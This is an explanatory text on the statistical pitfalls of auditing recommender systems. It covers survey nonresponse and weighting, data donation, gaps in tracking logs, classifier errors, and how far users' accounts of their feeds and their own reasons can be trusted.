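With 255 million American adults and 250,000 answers, the square root of their ratio is about 32. A correlation of only 0.01 produces an error of 0.01 × 32 × 0.5 = 0.16, or 16 percentage points. A random sample of about ten people would typically be as accurate, and Bradley and colleagues estimated that the survey in April 2021 was equivalent to a random sample of fewer than ten. The published confidence intervals were still too narrow to see on a graph, because they reflect only sampling error, which shrinks as a sample grows.

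A biased survey can also get the trend wrong, as this one did. Its error grew from a few points in January to 17 in May. Bradley and colleagues point out that this could happen without any change in people's willingness to answer. As vaccines became available to everyone, being vaccinated depended more on personal attitudes, which may also have affected who took surveys. A recommender audit could have the same problem if, for example, a new setting let users opt out of certain videos.

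The smaller poll's advantage came mainly from how Ipsos recruited its panel. Ipsos contacted people by post from a list of home addresses and gave tablets and internet access to those who had neither. Two of three other small or medium-sized online polls that Bradley and colleagues checked also missed the official figure, so being small doesn't in itself make a survey accurate.

### People whom platform surveys miss

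Platform surveys don't reach people who have quit. *Weights and Methodology Brief for the COVID-19 Symptom Survey* (Barkay, Cobb and colleagues, 2020) describes a sample that Facebook drew from its active adult users. Missing former users matters more for an audit than for a survey about Covid, because a bad feed may be the reason they left. Suppose 100 of an app's 1,000 users have a bad experience and 40 of them delete the app as a result. A survey of the remaining 960 would find 60 people with a bad experience, or about 6% instead of 10%. If the feed got worse and more of the unhappy users left, the reported rate could even fall.

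Heavy users are easy to reach. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes an in-feed survey at Meta in which the question could appear after any recommended video. Under such a design, someone who sees 200 videos a day has twenty times as many chances to get the question as someone who sees ten.

Children are harder to survey because researchers usually need a parent's permission as well as the child's. *Do You Have Two Minutes to Talk about Your Data?* (Keusch, Pankowska and colleagues, 2024) cites a Dutch study that asked 388 adolescents for their Instagram records. Parents agreed for 74% of them, but only 38% of the adolescents agreed, and 102 (26%) sent usable files. Many studies avoid the difficulty by surveying only adults, whose answers can't represent teenagers' if the recommender shows the two groups different things.

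Surveys can also miss small groups with extreme feeds. NORC, an American research organisation, analysed records donated by TikTok, Facebook and Instagram users and found that 10% of users saw about half of all the gambling content. If self-harm videos dominated the feeds of one user in 1,000 on a platform with 300 million users, 300,000 people would be affected, but a random sample of 1,000 users would have a 37% chance of including none of them. A larger sample helps, provided these people are as willing to answer as everyone else.

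### Weighting step by step

The usual correction, inverse propensity weighting, has three steps:

1. Estimate each invited person's chance of answering from characteristics known for everyone, such as age, country and activity. Analysts usually do this with logistic regression, a standard model for predicting a yes-or-no outcome.
2. Weight each answer by one divided by that chance. Someone with a 5% chance of answering stands for 20 people, including 19 who didn't answer.
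3. Check that the weighted respondents match the whole invited group on those characteristics.

Suppose a platform invites 10,000 users to take a survey, 2,000 of them heavy users and 8,000 light users. In the past week, 30% of the heavy users and 5% of the light users had a certain bad experience. That makes 600 + 400 = 1,000 people, so the true rate is 10%. If 20% of the heavy users and 5% of the light users answer, the platform gets 400 answers from each group.

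| | Invited | Answered | Said yes | Weight | Weighted yeses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 2,000 | 400 | 120 | 1 ÷ 0.20 = 5 | 600 |
| Light users | 8,000 | 400 | 20 | 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 | 400 |

Without weights, 140 of 800 respondents said yes, or 17.5%. With weights, the rate is 1,000 out of 10,000, which is the correct 10%.

To check balance, analysts often divide the difference between the sample and the target group on each characteristic by the target group's standard deviation. If heavy users make up 50% of respondents but 20% of those invited, the standardized difference is (0.50 − 0.20) ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. After weighting, it is zero. Bakhshi and colleagues accepted standardized differences below 0.1.

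Weighting makes the result less precise, because a few heavily weighted answers can sway it. A standard formula divides the number of answers by n × Σw² ÷ (Σw)², where w is each person's weight. Here the divisor is 1.36, so the 800 answers are about as informative as 588 from a simple random sample. Analysts often cap extreme weights to limit this loss of precision, but capping leaves some bias in place.

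Real data have many characteristics, and a slightly wrong model of who answers can leave the groups unbalanced. Imai and Ratkovic (2014), in *Covariate balancing propensity score*, therefore made balance part of the estimation. Their method chooses the chances of answering so that they satisfy this condition, as closely as possible when it is combined with the usual fitting criterion:

E[ T·X ÷ π(X) − (1 − T)·X ÷ (1 − π(X)) ] = 0

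In a survey, T is 1 for people who answered and 0 for those who didn't, X is one or more characteristics, π(X) is the estimated chance of answering, and E is the average over everyone invited. The condition requires respondents and nonrespondents to have the same weighted total of each characteristic. In the example, X is 1 for heavy users and 0 for light users. The 400 heavy users who answered contribute 400 ÷ 0.20 = 2,000, and the 1,600 who didn't contribute 1,600 ÷ 0.80 = 2,000, so the difference is zero.

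Facebook weighted its Covid survey in two stages. It first adjusted for differences between respondents and its active users, using age, gender, location and other internal data, and then adjusted the result to match the general adult population. For example, according to Barkay and colleagues, a respondent from a group that answers readily might get a weight of 100, and one from a more reluctant group might get 500. The survey was still off by 17 points after weighting.

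### When the experience affects who answers

Weighting assumes that, among people with the same measured characteristics, those who answer have had the same experiences on average as those who don't. Statisticians call this "missing at random". In the example, heavy users who had the bad experience must be as likely to answer as heavy users who didn't.

Suppose instead that people who had the experience are half as likely to answer as others with the same activity level, perhaps because they would rather not think about it. Or suppose they are twice as likely to answer, because they want to complain. In both cases, 400 heavy and 400 light users answer, as before.

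| People who had the experience are | Heavy users who say yes | Light users who say yes | Weighted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| As likely to answer as others | 120 | 20 | 10% |
| Half as likely | 71 | 10 | 6% |
| Twice as likely | 185 | 38 | 17% |

The weights are the same in all three rows and the balance check is perfect in each, so an auditor who saw only the survey could not tell which row was true. In the middle row, weighting makes the result worse. Without weights, 81 of 800 people say yes, about the correct 10%, because the surplus of heavy users happens to cancel the shortage of people with bad experiences.

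The bottom row probably resembles what happened with the vaccine surveys, where vaccinated people seem to have been more likely to answer than unvaccinated people. Facebook's weights left out education and race, which explains part of its survey's error. But a large US Census Bureau survey that weighted on both still overstated vaccination by 14 points. Andridge argues that people who opposed the vaccine were plausibly less willing to take a survey about the pandemic, whatever their age or education.

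Andridge's remedy is to report a range. The model has a setting that runs from 0, where the chance of answering depends only on demographics, to 1, where it depends only on a person's underlying tendency to be vaccinated. The right value can't be determined from the data, so Andridge calculated the result across all of them. The range included the official figure in every period for both surveys, and the midpoint for Facebook's survey was always close to it. But the ranges are wide, and for reluctance to get vaccinated, which has no official figure, the range from Facebook's survey spanned about 30 points.

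The method works best when the known characteristics predict the answer fairly well, as age predicted vaccination. Age and gender may be much weaker predictors of who saw a particular kind of video. A platform could use its logs for this, but an outside auditor usually can't.

Weighting only changes how much each collected answer counts, so it cannot recover the views of people who had no chance of answering, such as those who quit the platform before the survey. An auditor can only assume that they resemble current users with similar characteristics, which is doubtful if they left because of what they saw on the platform.

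### Facebook's notes on its teen research

In September 2021, *The Wall Street Journal* reported on internal Instagram research, including a 2019 slide headed "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". Facebook, which owned Instagram, responded by publishing two slide decks with a note beside each slide.

The survey showed each person six randomly chosen problems, such as loneliness or poor body image, and asked which they had experienced anywhere in the past 30 days. Anyone who reported at least one got follow-up questions about one of them, including whether Instagram had made it better or worse. The "one in three" was therefore a share of the girls who had reported a body image problem. According to the notes, fewer than 150 teenage girls across six countries answered those questions. Even in a random sample of 150, chance could move a one-in-three result by seven or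 eight percentage points either way.

Another objection in the notes is that the analysis didn't adjust for sampling or nonresponse, "which means the results are not generalizable to the broader Instagram user population". This is a sound objection to the slide's headline, but it doesn't establish whether the headline overstates or understates the harm. Girls whom Instagram had harmed may have been more eager to answer than others, or they may have avoided the survey or already left the app.

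The objection about nonresponse applies equally to the reassuring results. Raychoudhury (2021), writing as Facebook's head of research in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*, reported that on 11 of 12 issues, more of the affected girls thought Instagram made things better than thought it made them worse. Those figures come from the same kind of unweighted answers, so if nonresponse prevents us from concluding that Instagram harms a third of girls with body image problems, it also prevents us from concluding that Instagram helps more lonely girls than it hurts.

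Facebook did use the research to make decisions. According to the notes, the research was meant to suggest which product areas to prioritise, and internal research led to new resources for people with body image problems and a way to report content about eating disorders. This isn't necessarily inconsistent, since choosing what to work on first takes less evidence than estimating how many teenagers a product harms. But Facebook relied on the ranking of problems even though, as acknowledged in the notes, it can also change with who answers. Its researchers were weighting the Covid survey for nonresponse less than a year after they circulated the slides internally, so the company had the means to do better. An auditor can reasonably treat the slides as grounds for a properly sampled follow-up, but not as an estimate for all teenage girls.

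### Who agrees to share their records

Checking answers against logs doesn't avoid the problem, because people also choose whether to share their logs. In data donation, users download their own records from a platform and pass them to researchers. Keusch and colleagues asked 913 German Facebook users to do this, and 725 (79%) agreed. The researchers received files they could match to survey answers from only 345 people (38% of those asked). Of the 41 people who explained why they hadn't donated, 83% described a technical problem.

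Rates are lower when researchers ask a broader group. *Longitudinal Data Donation Behavior and Data Omission across Four Social Media Platforms* (2026) describes a study of 2,318 German adults who could donate data from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook or Instagram for a few euros. About 13% donated something, with rates ranging from 5.8% of TikTok users to 8.2% of Instagram users. Six months later, 68% of these donors didn't donate again. About one donor in seven deleted part of their data before donating it, mostly comments, searches and contact lists. None of them deleted their TikTok watch history, the data most needed for a recommender audit.

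People's stated willingness to donate their data is a poor guide to whether they will. Kmetty and Stefkovics (2025), in *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment*, compared stated willingness with what the same people did nine months later and found an association of only 0.28. *How Much Data Should I Request?* (2026) reports that asking for a longer period of Facebook or Instagram data increased dropout, largely because the platforms took longer to deliver the files.

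People who donate their data don't differ from other people in a consistent way, so auditors can't borrow a correction from another study. In *Insights from an experiment crowdsourcing data from thousands of US Amazon users* (2024), older people were already underrepresented, and refusals made this worse. In a Dutch study by Ernesto de León, which Bruns (2026) reports in *How Representative Are Data Donations?*, donors were older, better educated and more skilled with technology than average. The team invited about 4,600 people from a random sample of the population, and about 500 donated.

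De León concluded that donors are different, but not different enough to change most findings about relationships between variables. A few correlations did change direction, but the result is still encouraging for research on those relationships. It is less useful to an auditor who wants to know what share of users saw something, because that share depends directly on who is in the sample.

For an audit, the most important differences between donors and non-donors may be in how they use and view the platform. Keusch and colleagues found that the two groups used Facebook about equally often. But among people who had agreed to donate, those who trusted researchers more were more likely to succeed in doing so, while those who trusted Facebook more were less likely to. A sample of donors may therefore be more critical of the platform than its users in general.

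*Digital trace data collection through data donation* (2020) recommends also giving everyone a questionnaire, so that researchers can see how non-donors differ and weight the donors accordingly. This weighting corrects only for refusals at the donation stage. Keusch and colleagues note that many people are unwilling to install tracking software, yet everyone in their study had already joined an online panel and installed such software on at least one device. Even the non-donors were therefore probably less worried about privacy than most Facebook users.

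## What logs leave out

Studies of self-report usually treat the log as the truth and count any difference from it as the respondent's mistake. This is sometimes fair, as with phone companies' records of the calls and texts on their networks. An earlier study compared people's answers with those records, and Jürgens, Stark and Magin (2020), in *Two Half-Truths Make a Whole*, describe it as a rare case with a true baseline. The study found both overreporting and underreporting. Because the companies' records are close to complete, most of the error must lie in the answers.

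Other gaps between survey answers and logs arise because the log is incomplete. *Measuring Facebook use* (Pankowska, Bach and colleagues, 2024) compared survey answers from members of a German online panel with data from tracking apps on their phones and computers. The two sources agreed fairly well for about two thirds of people. The remaining third were very likely to say they used Facebook every day, but the apps recorded almost no Facebook use. This is probably partly because they mostly used Facebook on a device without a tracking app. Some participants also donated their records from Facebook itself, which supported this explanation.

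A survey answer and a log can disagree even when both are correct. Suppose a woman opens a story from the headlines page of a news app and later says that the app showed it to her. If an auditor checks her answer against a log of the app's personalised recommendations, the story may be missing from the log, and her correct answer will look wrong.

### Devices and apps that trackers miss

A platform's own servers record a person's use on every device where they log in, so missing devices can't explain why Facebook users who typed in their time reported four hours a day when the servers recorded 1.3. But outsiders rarely get server logs. Instead, they usually pay members of a survey panel to install software that records the websites they visit and the apps they open.

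*When survey science met web tracking* (Bosch and Revilla, 2022) describes what can go wrong with web tracking data. It adapts the Total Survey Error framework, which survey researchers use to trace errors to the stage where they arise. *A Total Error Framework for Digital Traces of Human Behavior* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2021) offers a parallel framework for data taken from platforms.

| Type of error | How it arises in tracking data |
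|---|---|
| Specification | The researchers count the wrong pages or actions as the behaviour they want to study |
| Measurement | The tracker misses part of a person's activity, or records someone else's |
| Processing | A coder or program mislabels a page |
| Coverage | Some people own only devices that the software can't track |
| Sampling | The people selected differ by chance from the population |
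| Missing data | People refuse to take part, or the tracker records nothing from them |
| Adjustment | The weights, or the values filled in for missing data, are wrong |

Bosch and Revilla applied the framework to their own study of political polarisation. In Spain, Italy and Portugal, between 80% and 86% of participants had at least one device or browser without the tracking software. Simulations suggested that the average time online in the data was about 14% too low. The true shortfall is probably larger, because the simulations ignored people who had the software on only some of their phones or computers.

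Bosch Jover, Sturgis and colleagues (2025) found in *Uncovering digital trace data biases* that gaps in logged data depend mainly on the number and type of devices people use, rather than on personal characteristics. Weighting by age or education is therefore unlikely to fix the data. An auditor would need to know which devices each person uses, and the obvious way to find out is to ask them.

Audits of phone apps face a more basic problem, because none of the tracking technologies that Bosch and Revilla knew of could record what happens inside an app. A tracker might show that someone had TikTok open for 40 minutes, but not which videos it played. Tracking is more informative in a web browser, but the software still missed private browsing for 6% to 14% of participants. For another 12% to 21%, it recorded only the name of the site, so a newspaper's sports and politics pages looked the same.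 Some trackers also let people pause them or exclude particular sites.

When a tracker records no visits to a site, researchers must decide whether to enter a zero or treat the value as missing. To decide, Bosch and Revilla asked participants whether they had visited certain sites on untracked devices. For Twitter, 12% of Spanish participants and 19% of Italian ones had no recorded visits but said they had used it on an untracked device, so entering zeros would have counted them as non-users.

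The gap between answers and logs also depends on which device carries the tracker. Jürgens and colleagues asked German panel members how long they spent online on a typical day and then collected tracking data for two weeks. On average, people with data only from a computer reported six minutes a day more than the tracker recorded. For people with data only from a phone or tablet, the gap was more than two and a half hours. After adjusting for age, sex, education, income and reported time online, the gaps in the two groups still differed by about two hours, although the phone and tablet group had only 25 people.

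Jürgens and colleagues consider three explanations. The software may have recorded too little, for instance because phones lock themselves automatically. People who agree to phone tracking may overestimate how much they use their phones, or use them less while being tracked. Participants may also have gone online on a computer that the researchers weren't tracking, which their answers would include because the question covered all internet use.

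The researchers recommend including device type as a "canary" variable in any analysis. They tested this by artificially inflating the reported hours of phone-only participants. A model that ignored device type then found a link between tracked time online and seeing society as polarised, which the real data did not support. Adding device type removed the false link. A device effect is only a warning of possible measurement error, though, because people who mainly use phones may also differ from others in ways unrelated to measurement.

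### Shared devices and accounts

A log identifies a device or an account, which more than one person may use. Bosch and Revilla cite a study of a Spanish tracking panel in which participants shared more than 60% of their desktop computers, 40% of their laptops and tablets, and 9% of their smartphones. In their example, someone reads an hour of conservative news and their father reads an hour of liberal news on the same computer, so the log shows one person reading equal amounts of both.

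When a child watches cartoons on a parent's video account, the log correctly records what the platform recommended to the account, and the child's viewing may influence later recommendations. But the log doesn't show who was watching, so an auditor who wants to know what the parent saw would have to ask.

### What a news app recommended and what people opened

A recommendation log can also include items that never reached the screen, for example because the user didn't scroll far enough. In *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, Park (2026) audits an unnamed mobile news app using its internal logs from January to June 2026. The data cover 1,583 user profiles, 95,143 recommended articles in 4,613 daily lists, and 17,512 clicks.

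Park separates three kinds of record. The preference record contains the topics and news sources users chose when they signed up, along with any later changes. The exposure record contains the ranked list of articles the system generated for a user on a given day. The consumption record contains the articles the user opened. Park compares the records with each other and with what chance alone would produce.

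| Comparison | Observed | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| User's most-clicked topic is among their chosen topics | 77% | 62% |
| Overlap between chosen topics and the three most-clicked topics (0 to 1) | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Clicked article is on that day's list | 11.3% | 9.1% |
| Clicked article is in the top five of that day's list | 5.0% | 3.4% |

When Park shuffled the chosen topics among users, the match between what people say they want and what they read fell only from the 77% in the first row to 62%, largely because some topics are popular with nearly everyone. The overlap score in the second row is the number of topics in both sets divided by the number in either. It is low partly because of how it is defined, since someone who chose ten topics can't score above 0.3 when the other set has at most three.

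For the third row, Park used the 11,440 clicks made on days when the log held a list of recommendations for the user who clicked. Only 11.3% of these clicks were on an article from that list. A random list of the same length, drawn from everything the app recommended to anyone that day, would have matched 9.1% of the clicks, and a list of the articles the app recommended most often to other users would have matched 9.5%. The recommendations therefore matched people's clicks slightly better than either baseline, but Park doesn't claim that they caused the clicks.

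Headline sections accounted for 65% of clicks, topic pages for 14%, and the home page and feed for 9%. On days with a saved list, nearly nine in ten clicks were on articles missing from it. Users must have seen those articles to click on them, so an auditor who treated the list as a full record of what the app showed users would reject many correct survey answers.

The lists can also include articles that users never saw, because they record what the system generated for each user. Park describes this as availability "rather than verified viewport-level impressions" (the viewport is the part of a page visible on the screen). The log doesn't show whether the user scrolled to the list, or whether a click came before or after the app generated the list. The 11.3% is therefore not a click-through rate, which would require knowing how many recommended articles users had in view.

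A platform can fix part of this by logging each item as it enters the screen, but the log still won't show whether anyone was looking. Even a click records only that someone opened an article. Researchers sometimes set a minimum time, such as counting an article as read if it stays open for 120 seconds, but this has the same weakness as watch time. The times may also be estimates. On iPhones, the tracker that Jürgens and colleagues used had to infer them from the timing of network traffic.

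Park also tested whether users read more narrowly than the app recommends. The most common topic made up 37% of recommendations but 69% of clicks. Part of this gap arises because someone who clicks five times can't cover as many topics as a list of 100 articles, so Park drew a random sample from each user's recommendations, equal in size to their number of clicks. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how evenly articles are spread across topics, the average gap was 0.29 before this adjustment. Afterwards, it was 0.03 among users with at least five clicks and close to zero among those with at least ten. Some narrowing remained in the top topic's share, which was about seven percentage points higher in clicks than in the matched recommendations among the 251 users with the fullest records.

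Sparse data had a similar effect when Park trained models to identify users whose clicks differed most from their chosen topics. The best model ranked a randomly chosen high-mismatch user above a low-mismatch one 86% of the time, but only 70% of the time among users with at least five clicks. The median user in the third with the greatest mismatch had two clicks. These figures come from one app, and Park doesn't expect them to hold elsewhere.

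### Labels on logged content

Before an auditor can count one kind of content in a log, someone has to decide which items belong to it. Bosch and Revilla tested how much such decisions matter by computing "online news media exposure" in every way they considered reasonable. Varying choices such as the list of news sites and the number of days gave them 3,573 versions of the variable. The average correlation between versions was 0.40 in Spain and 0.51 in Italy. The meta-analysis by Parry and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.38 between self-reports and logs. Two researchers could therefore get measures from the same log that differ almost as much as self-reports and logs typically do.

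Large platforms have too much content to label by hand, so they rely on classifiers, programs that sort items automatically. Even a very accurate classifier can badly distort a count of the people who saw harmful content. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless video in 1,000, and a user sees 200 videos a day, the average in the TikTok study by Griffiths and colleagues. If all the videos are harmless and the errors are random, the chance that the classifier flags at least one of the week's 1,400 videos is 1 − 0.999^1,400, or 75%. Three quarters of such users would appear in the log as having seen harmful content, though none had. The same errors would add only 0.1 percentage points to the share of videos flagged.

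These errors also make heavy users look more exposed. With the same classifier, the chance of a false flag in a week would be about 2% for someone who sees three videos a day and 99% for someone who sees 650.

A company's labels also depend on its rules. If the rules ban praise of self-starvation but allow diet tips, the log may count a crash-diet video as acceptable. A user who says in a survey that they saw harmful diet content is using a broader definition than the company's, and isn't necessarily mistaken. If the company tightened its rules, the log would show more harmful content even if the feed stayed the same.

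Agreement between answers and logs also varies with the kind of content. Bruns (2026), in *Testing the Reliability of Survey and Tracking Data on News Consumption*, reports on a study by Milin Zhang of nearly 700 people in Germany, in which coders labelled the 5,000 most-visited sites by hand. Self-reports and tracking data correlated strongly for mainstream political information but much less for alternative media. This is a problem for auditors because they are often looking for unusual content, and a weak correlation alone doesn't show which source is wrong.

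### Estimating the errors in both sources at once

If neither source is reliable enough to check the other, a researcher can try to estimate the errors in both. Oberski, Kirchner and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the quality of survey and administrative data with generalized multitrait-multimethod models*, developed a method for doing this with surveys and official records. It requires measuring several behaviours, called traits, with each of several methods. In the basic version of the model, each measurement has four parts:

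measurement = constant + (a × true value) + (b × method effect) + random error

The method effect is a person's tendency to score too high or too low on everything measured the same way. Someone who exaggerates all their answers has a high method effect for surveys, and someone whose main phone has no tracker has a low one for logs.

As a simple example, suppose a survey and a log both measure how long people spend on Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. Assume that each source is equally accurate for all three apps, and that the data show these correlations:

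| Pair of measurements | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Facebook answer and Facebook log | 0.48 |
| Facebook answer and Instagram log | 0.24 |
| Facebook answer and YouTube log | 0.12 |
| Facebook answer and Instagram answer | 0.34 |
| Facebook answer and YouTube answer | 0.25 |

The calculation has four steps:

1. Errors weaken the first three correlations by the same factor, so dividing by 0.48 removes their effect. The true correlation between Facebook and Instagram use is 0.24 ÷ 0.48 = 0.5, and between Facebook and YouTube use it is 0.12 ÷ 0.48 = 0.25.
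2. The last two correlations both include the survey's method effect, so subtracting one from the other cancels it. They differ by 0.09, while the true correlations differ by 0.25. True use therefore explains 0.09 ÷ 0.25 = 36% of the variation in answers.
3. True use contributes 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.18 to the correlation of 0.34 between the Facebook and Instagram answers. The remaining 0.16 is the method effect, which explains 16% of the variation in answers. The other 48% is random error.
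4. The correlation between the Facebook answer and the Facebook log, squared, equals the true-use share of the answers multiplied by that of the logs. The share for the logs is therefore 0.48² ÷ 0.36 = 64%.

The log is the better measure in this example, but more than a third of its variation is still error. Oberski and colleagues require at least three traits because, with only Facebook and Instagram, there would be nothing to subtract in the second step. In practice, software estimates all the quantities together and allows accuracy to differ between apps.

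The model assumes that the answer and the log measure the same behaviour, that the two methods' effects are unrelated to each other and to true use, and that the remaining errors are independent. It is doubtful that the effect of tracking is unrelated to true use, because people who spend more time online may own more devices, in which case the tracker would miss more of their activity. The model relies on correlations, so it can't be used to estimate how far an average is from the truth.

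*Estimating Measurement Quality in Digital Trace Data and Surveys* (Cernat, Keusch and colleagues, 2024) applied a model of this kind to 1,815 members of a German panel. The study covered five smartphone activities: calls, text messages, photos, social media and web browsing. Participants answered questions about these in two of three formats, chosen at random, and tracking software recorded how many times they did each activity and for how long.

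On average, only about 35% of the variation in the measurements reflected the behaviour itself. An earlier analysis of 2,460 survey questions found an equivalent figure of 64%. The logs generally measured behaviour better than the survey answers did, especially time spent, but they were very poor for text messages and photos. Both sources were better for social media and browsing. Among the survey formats, a seven-point frequency scale worked best.

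Both sources may be better than the 35% suggests. Correlations between answers and logs were close to zero for many activities, but the measures within each source agreed fairly well. When Cernat and colleagues analysed the sources separately, the estimated quality was much higher. One explanation they offer is that the survey measured how much people feel they use their phones, while the logs measured recorded use. If so, the model's main assumption fails, and it treats a real difference between felt and recorded use as error in both sources.

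## Asking users why they see what they see

Even a complete record of what a feed displayed doesn't show why the system chose those items. Companies usually don't release the ranking scores that might explain it, so researchers often ask users instead. But researchers can ask a question such as "Why do you see so many diet videos?" to learn any of three things, and the answer is much better evidence for some of them than for others.

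| What the researcher wants to know | A possible answer | What the answer can establish |
|---|---|---|
| What the user believes about the system | "It thinks I want to lose weight" | The belief itself, which may affect how she uses the app |
| Why she watched the videos | "I wanted to know if the diet works" | The reasons she was aware of, but not every influence on her |
| Why the system recommended them | "I searched for a gym" | Nothing by itself, though it suggests something to test |

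### What users believe about their feeds

In 2015, many Facebook users didn't know that their feed left anything out. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 users from around Champaign, Illinois, chosen to roughly match the US population on age, gender, race and income. One question asked whether a public story would appear in their feed if an imagined friend, Sarah, shared it with all her friends. From this and similar questions, the researchers concluded that 25 of the 40 (62.5%) were unaware of any filtering. Even if the sample had been random, chance could have moved that figure by 15 percentage points either way.

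The unaware users had other explanations for posts they missed, such as scrolling too fast or visiting too rarely. Seven assumed that friends who never appeared in their feed didn't post. Some thought a friend was hiding posts from them because the two weren't close. They learned otherwise from FeedVis, which listed everything their friends had posted over up to a week beside the posts Facebook had put in their feed. If a survey had asked these people why they never saw a certain friend's posts, they would have sincerely blamed themselves or their friends instead of Facebook's selection of posts.

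Years of using Facebook made no noticeable difference to whether participants knew about the filtering, but active use did. All seven who managed a Facebook page or group knew, because Facebook showed them how many people each post had reached. A survey that recruits mainly creators would therefore overstate what ordinary users know.

Awareness is probably much higher now. On 7 May 2025, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, surveyed 100 American users of Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. 92 thought their interactions affected what platforms later recommended to them, and 57 thought their interactions affected what other people were recommended. The earlier 37.5% and this 92% can't be compared directly, though. People who take online surveys for money may know more about algorithms than most people do. The 2025 question also mentioned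 likes, comments and watch times as possible influences, which made "yes" an easy guess, while the Sarah question gave no such hint.

People can also know that an algorithm responds to behaviour but misunderstand how. Eslami and colleagues cite a study in which users blocked new mothers because they thought these women posted too many baby pictures, not realising that the pictures appeared so often because they were popular with other users.

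### Acting on those beliefs

A mistaken belief still matters to an audit if people act on it. Fedorova and colleagues asked people whether they had ever deliberately interacted with an item, or avoided doing so, to change what a platform recommended. They asked anyone who said yes for an example, and randomized the order of the questions about people's own recommendations and those about other people's.

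| Deliberate action | Yes | No | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interacted to affect own recommendations | 68 | 27 | 5 |
| Avoided interacting to affect own recommendations | 62 | 30 | 8 |
| Interacted to affect other people's recommendations | 20 | 79 | 1 |
| Avoided interacting to affect other people's recommendations | 20 | 75 | 5 |

Thirty-two people had tried to influence what others saw. Of the 20 who had interacted with something for this purpose, 16 wanted to promote a source they liked or supported. Of the 20 who had avoided interacting, 8 were trying not to spread content they considered harmful. Fedorova and colleagues asked whether people had ever done these things, so a yes could refer to a single occasion. They present the survey as preliminary.

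An experiment confirms that people change their behaviour to suit what they believe about an algorithm. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player and analysed how 657 people used it over two five-minute sessions each. Before the second session, the researchers told one group that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, another that it would give more weight to listening time, and a third nothing new. The player actually picked songs at random for everyone. The group told about likes and dislikes rated an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 in the group told about listening time.

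Cen and colleagues also told a random half of participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end. That half gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than the others, and made 6.9 more clicks on controls such as pause and rewind, which the instructions never mentioned. This suggests that participants were not just taking the instructions as a hint about what the researchers wanted.

Afterwards, about 47% of participants described steering the recommendations on platforms they used in daily life. This figure is rough because ChatGPT classified the written answers in ten separate sessions, and the results had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. One participant hated a particular Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up in order to hear similar bands. Others ignored songs they enjoyed so that the app wouldn't recommend too many like them. A log would record the thumbs-up as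 a like and show nothing for the ignored songs, so researchers would have to ask users to learn their reasons.

### How well people know their own reasons

Psychologists have long disputed whether such answers can be trusted. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices, and that when asked for a reason, they name a cause that seems plausible. Whether their answer is right then depends on whether the real cause is noticeable and plausible.

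In their best-known study, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 shoppers to pick the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when asked directly.

People also blamed things that had no effect. In another study, students watched a film while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise made no detectable difference to their ratings of the film, but 55% said it had lowered at least one rating.

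Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They also acknowledged that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that some participants may have been right that another factor mattered more than the one under study. Adair and Spinner similarly argued in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) that the evidence doesn't hold up once one allows for participants responding to cues about what the researchers expect. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the philosophical objection that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. On this view, a shopper could describe accurately how she compared the stockings without knowing that their position had influenced her.

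The strongest recent evidence favours self-reports. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that differed on nine attributes, such as a home's size or the quality of a film's plot. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained their choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Excluding people who had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, lowered the correlations only slightly.

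Participants were also more accurate than observers who had seen all their choices and earned money for correct guesses. This comparison matters because, as *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* explains, people can report a mental process accurately by inferring it from their own behaviour, without conscious access to it. An auditor can use a correct answer whether it came from conscious access or inference, but an inferred answer is likely to be wrong when the real cause is one people wouldn't think of.

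These results are compatible because Morris and colleagues asked about attributes that participants had in front of them and were deliberately weighing, while the shoppers didn't regard position as a reason. Someone who watches a cooking video can probably say whether the recipe or the presenter attracted her, but she is less likely to know whether she watched it because it came first in the list or began playing automatically. An auditor who wants to measure the effect of position should randomize the order and check the log.

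The music experiment gives mixed evidence on how well people notice such influences. Participants who received new information about the algorithm were 16 to 23 percentage points more likely than the others to say they had changed their behaviour between sessions. But some participants who received no new information and expected no recommendations also said they had changed their behaviour, perhaps because they were getting used to the player.

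### When users test a system together

Users can discover a fault without understanding its cause. *Everyday algorithm auditing* uses its title as a term for users noticing and investigating harmful algorithmic behaviour during ordinary use. In the typical sequence it describes, someone spots a problem and tells others, and they form and test theories about it, sometimes until the company fixes the problem.

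In one case, a researcher posted a picture on Twitter of himself and a Black colleague, and the site's automatic cropping showed only the researcher, who was white. Other users tried more pictures and posted evidence for and against a pattern. Twitter said it had tested the cropping for bias before using it, but in those tests it hadn't anticipated how people would use the feature. In another case, a team spent months removing gender and racial bias from software that writes image captions. The team learned only after releasing it that the software labelled mosques and synagogues as churches.

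Formal audits miss such faults partly because auditors test for problems they already have in mind. Users have a wider range of backgrounds and use a system in ways its designers never considered. The same paper describes business owners who investigated whether Yelp's review filter penalised companies that didn't advertise, and video creators who found that YouTube was removing advertising income from LGBTQ+ content. These case studies are mostly of successful investigations, so they don't show how often users' suspicions are correct.

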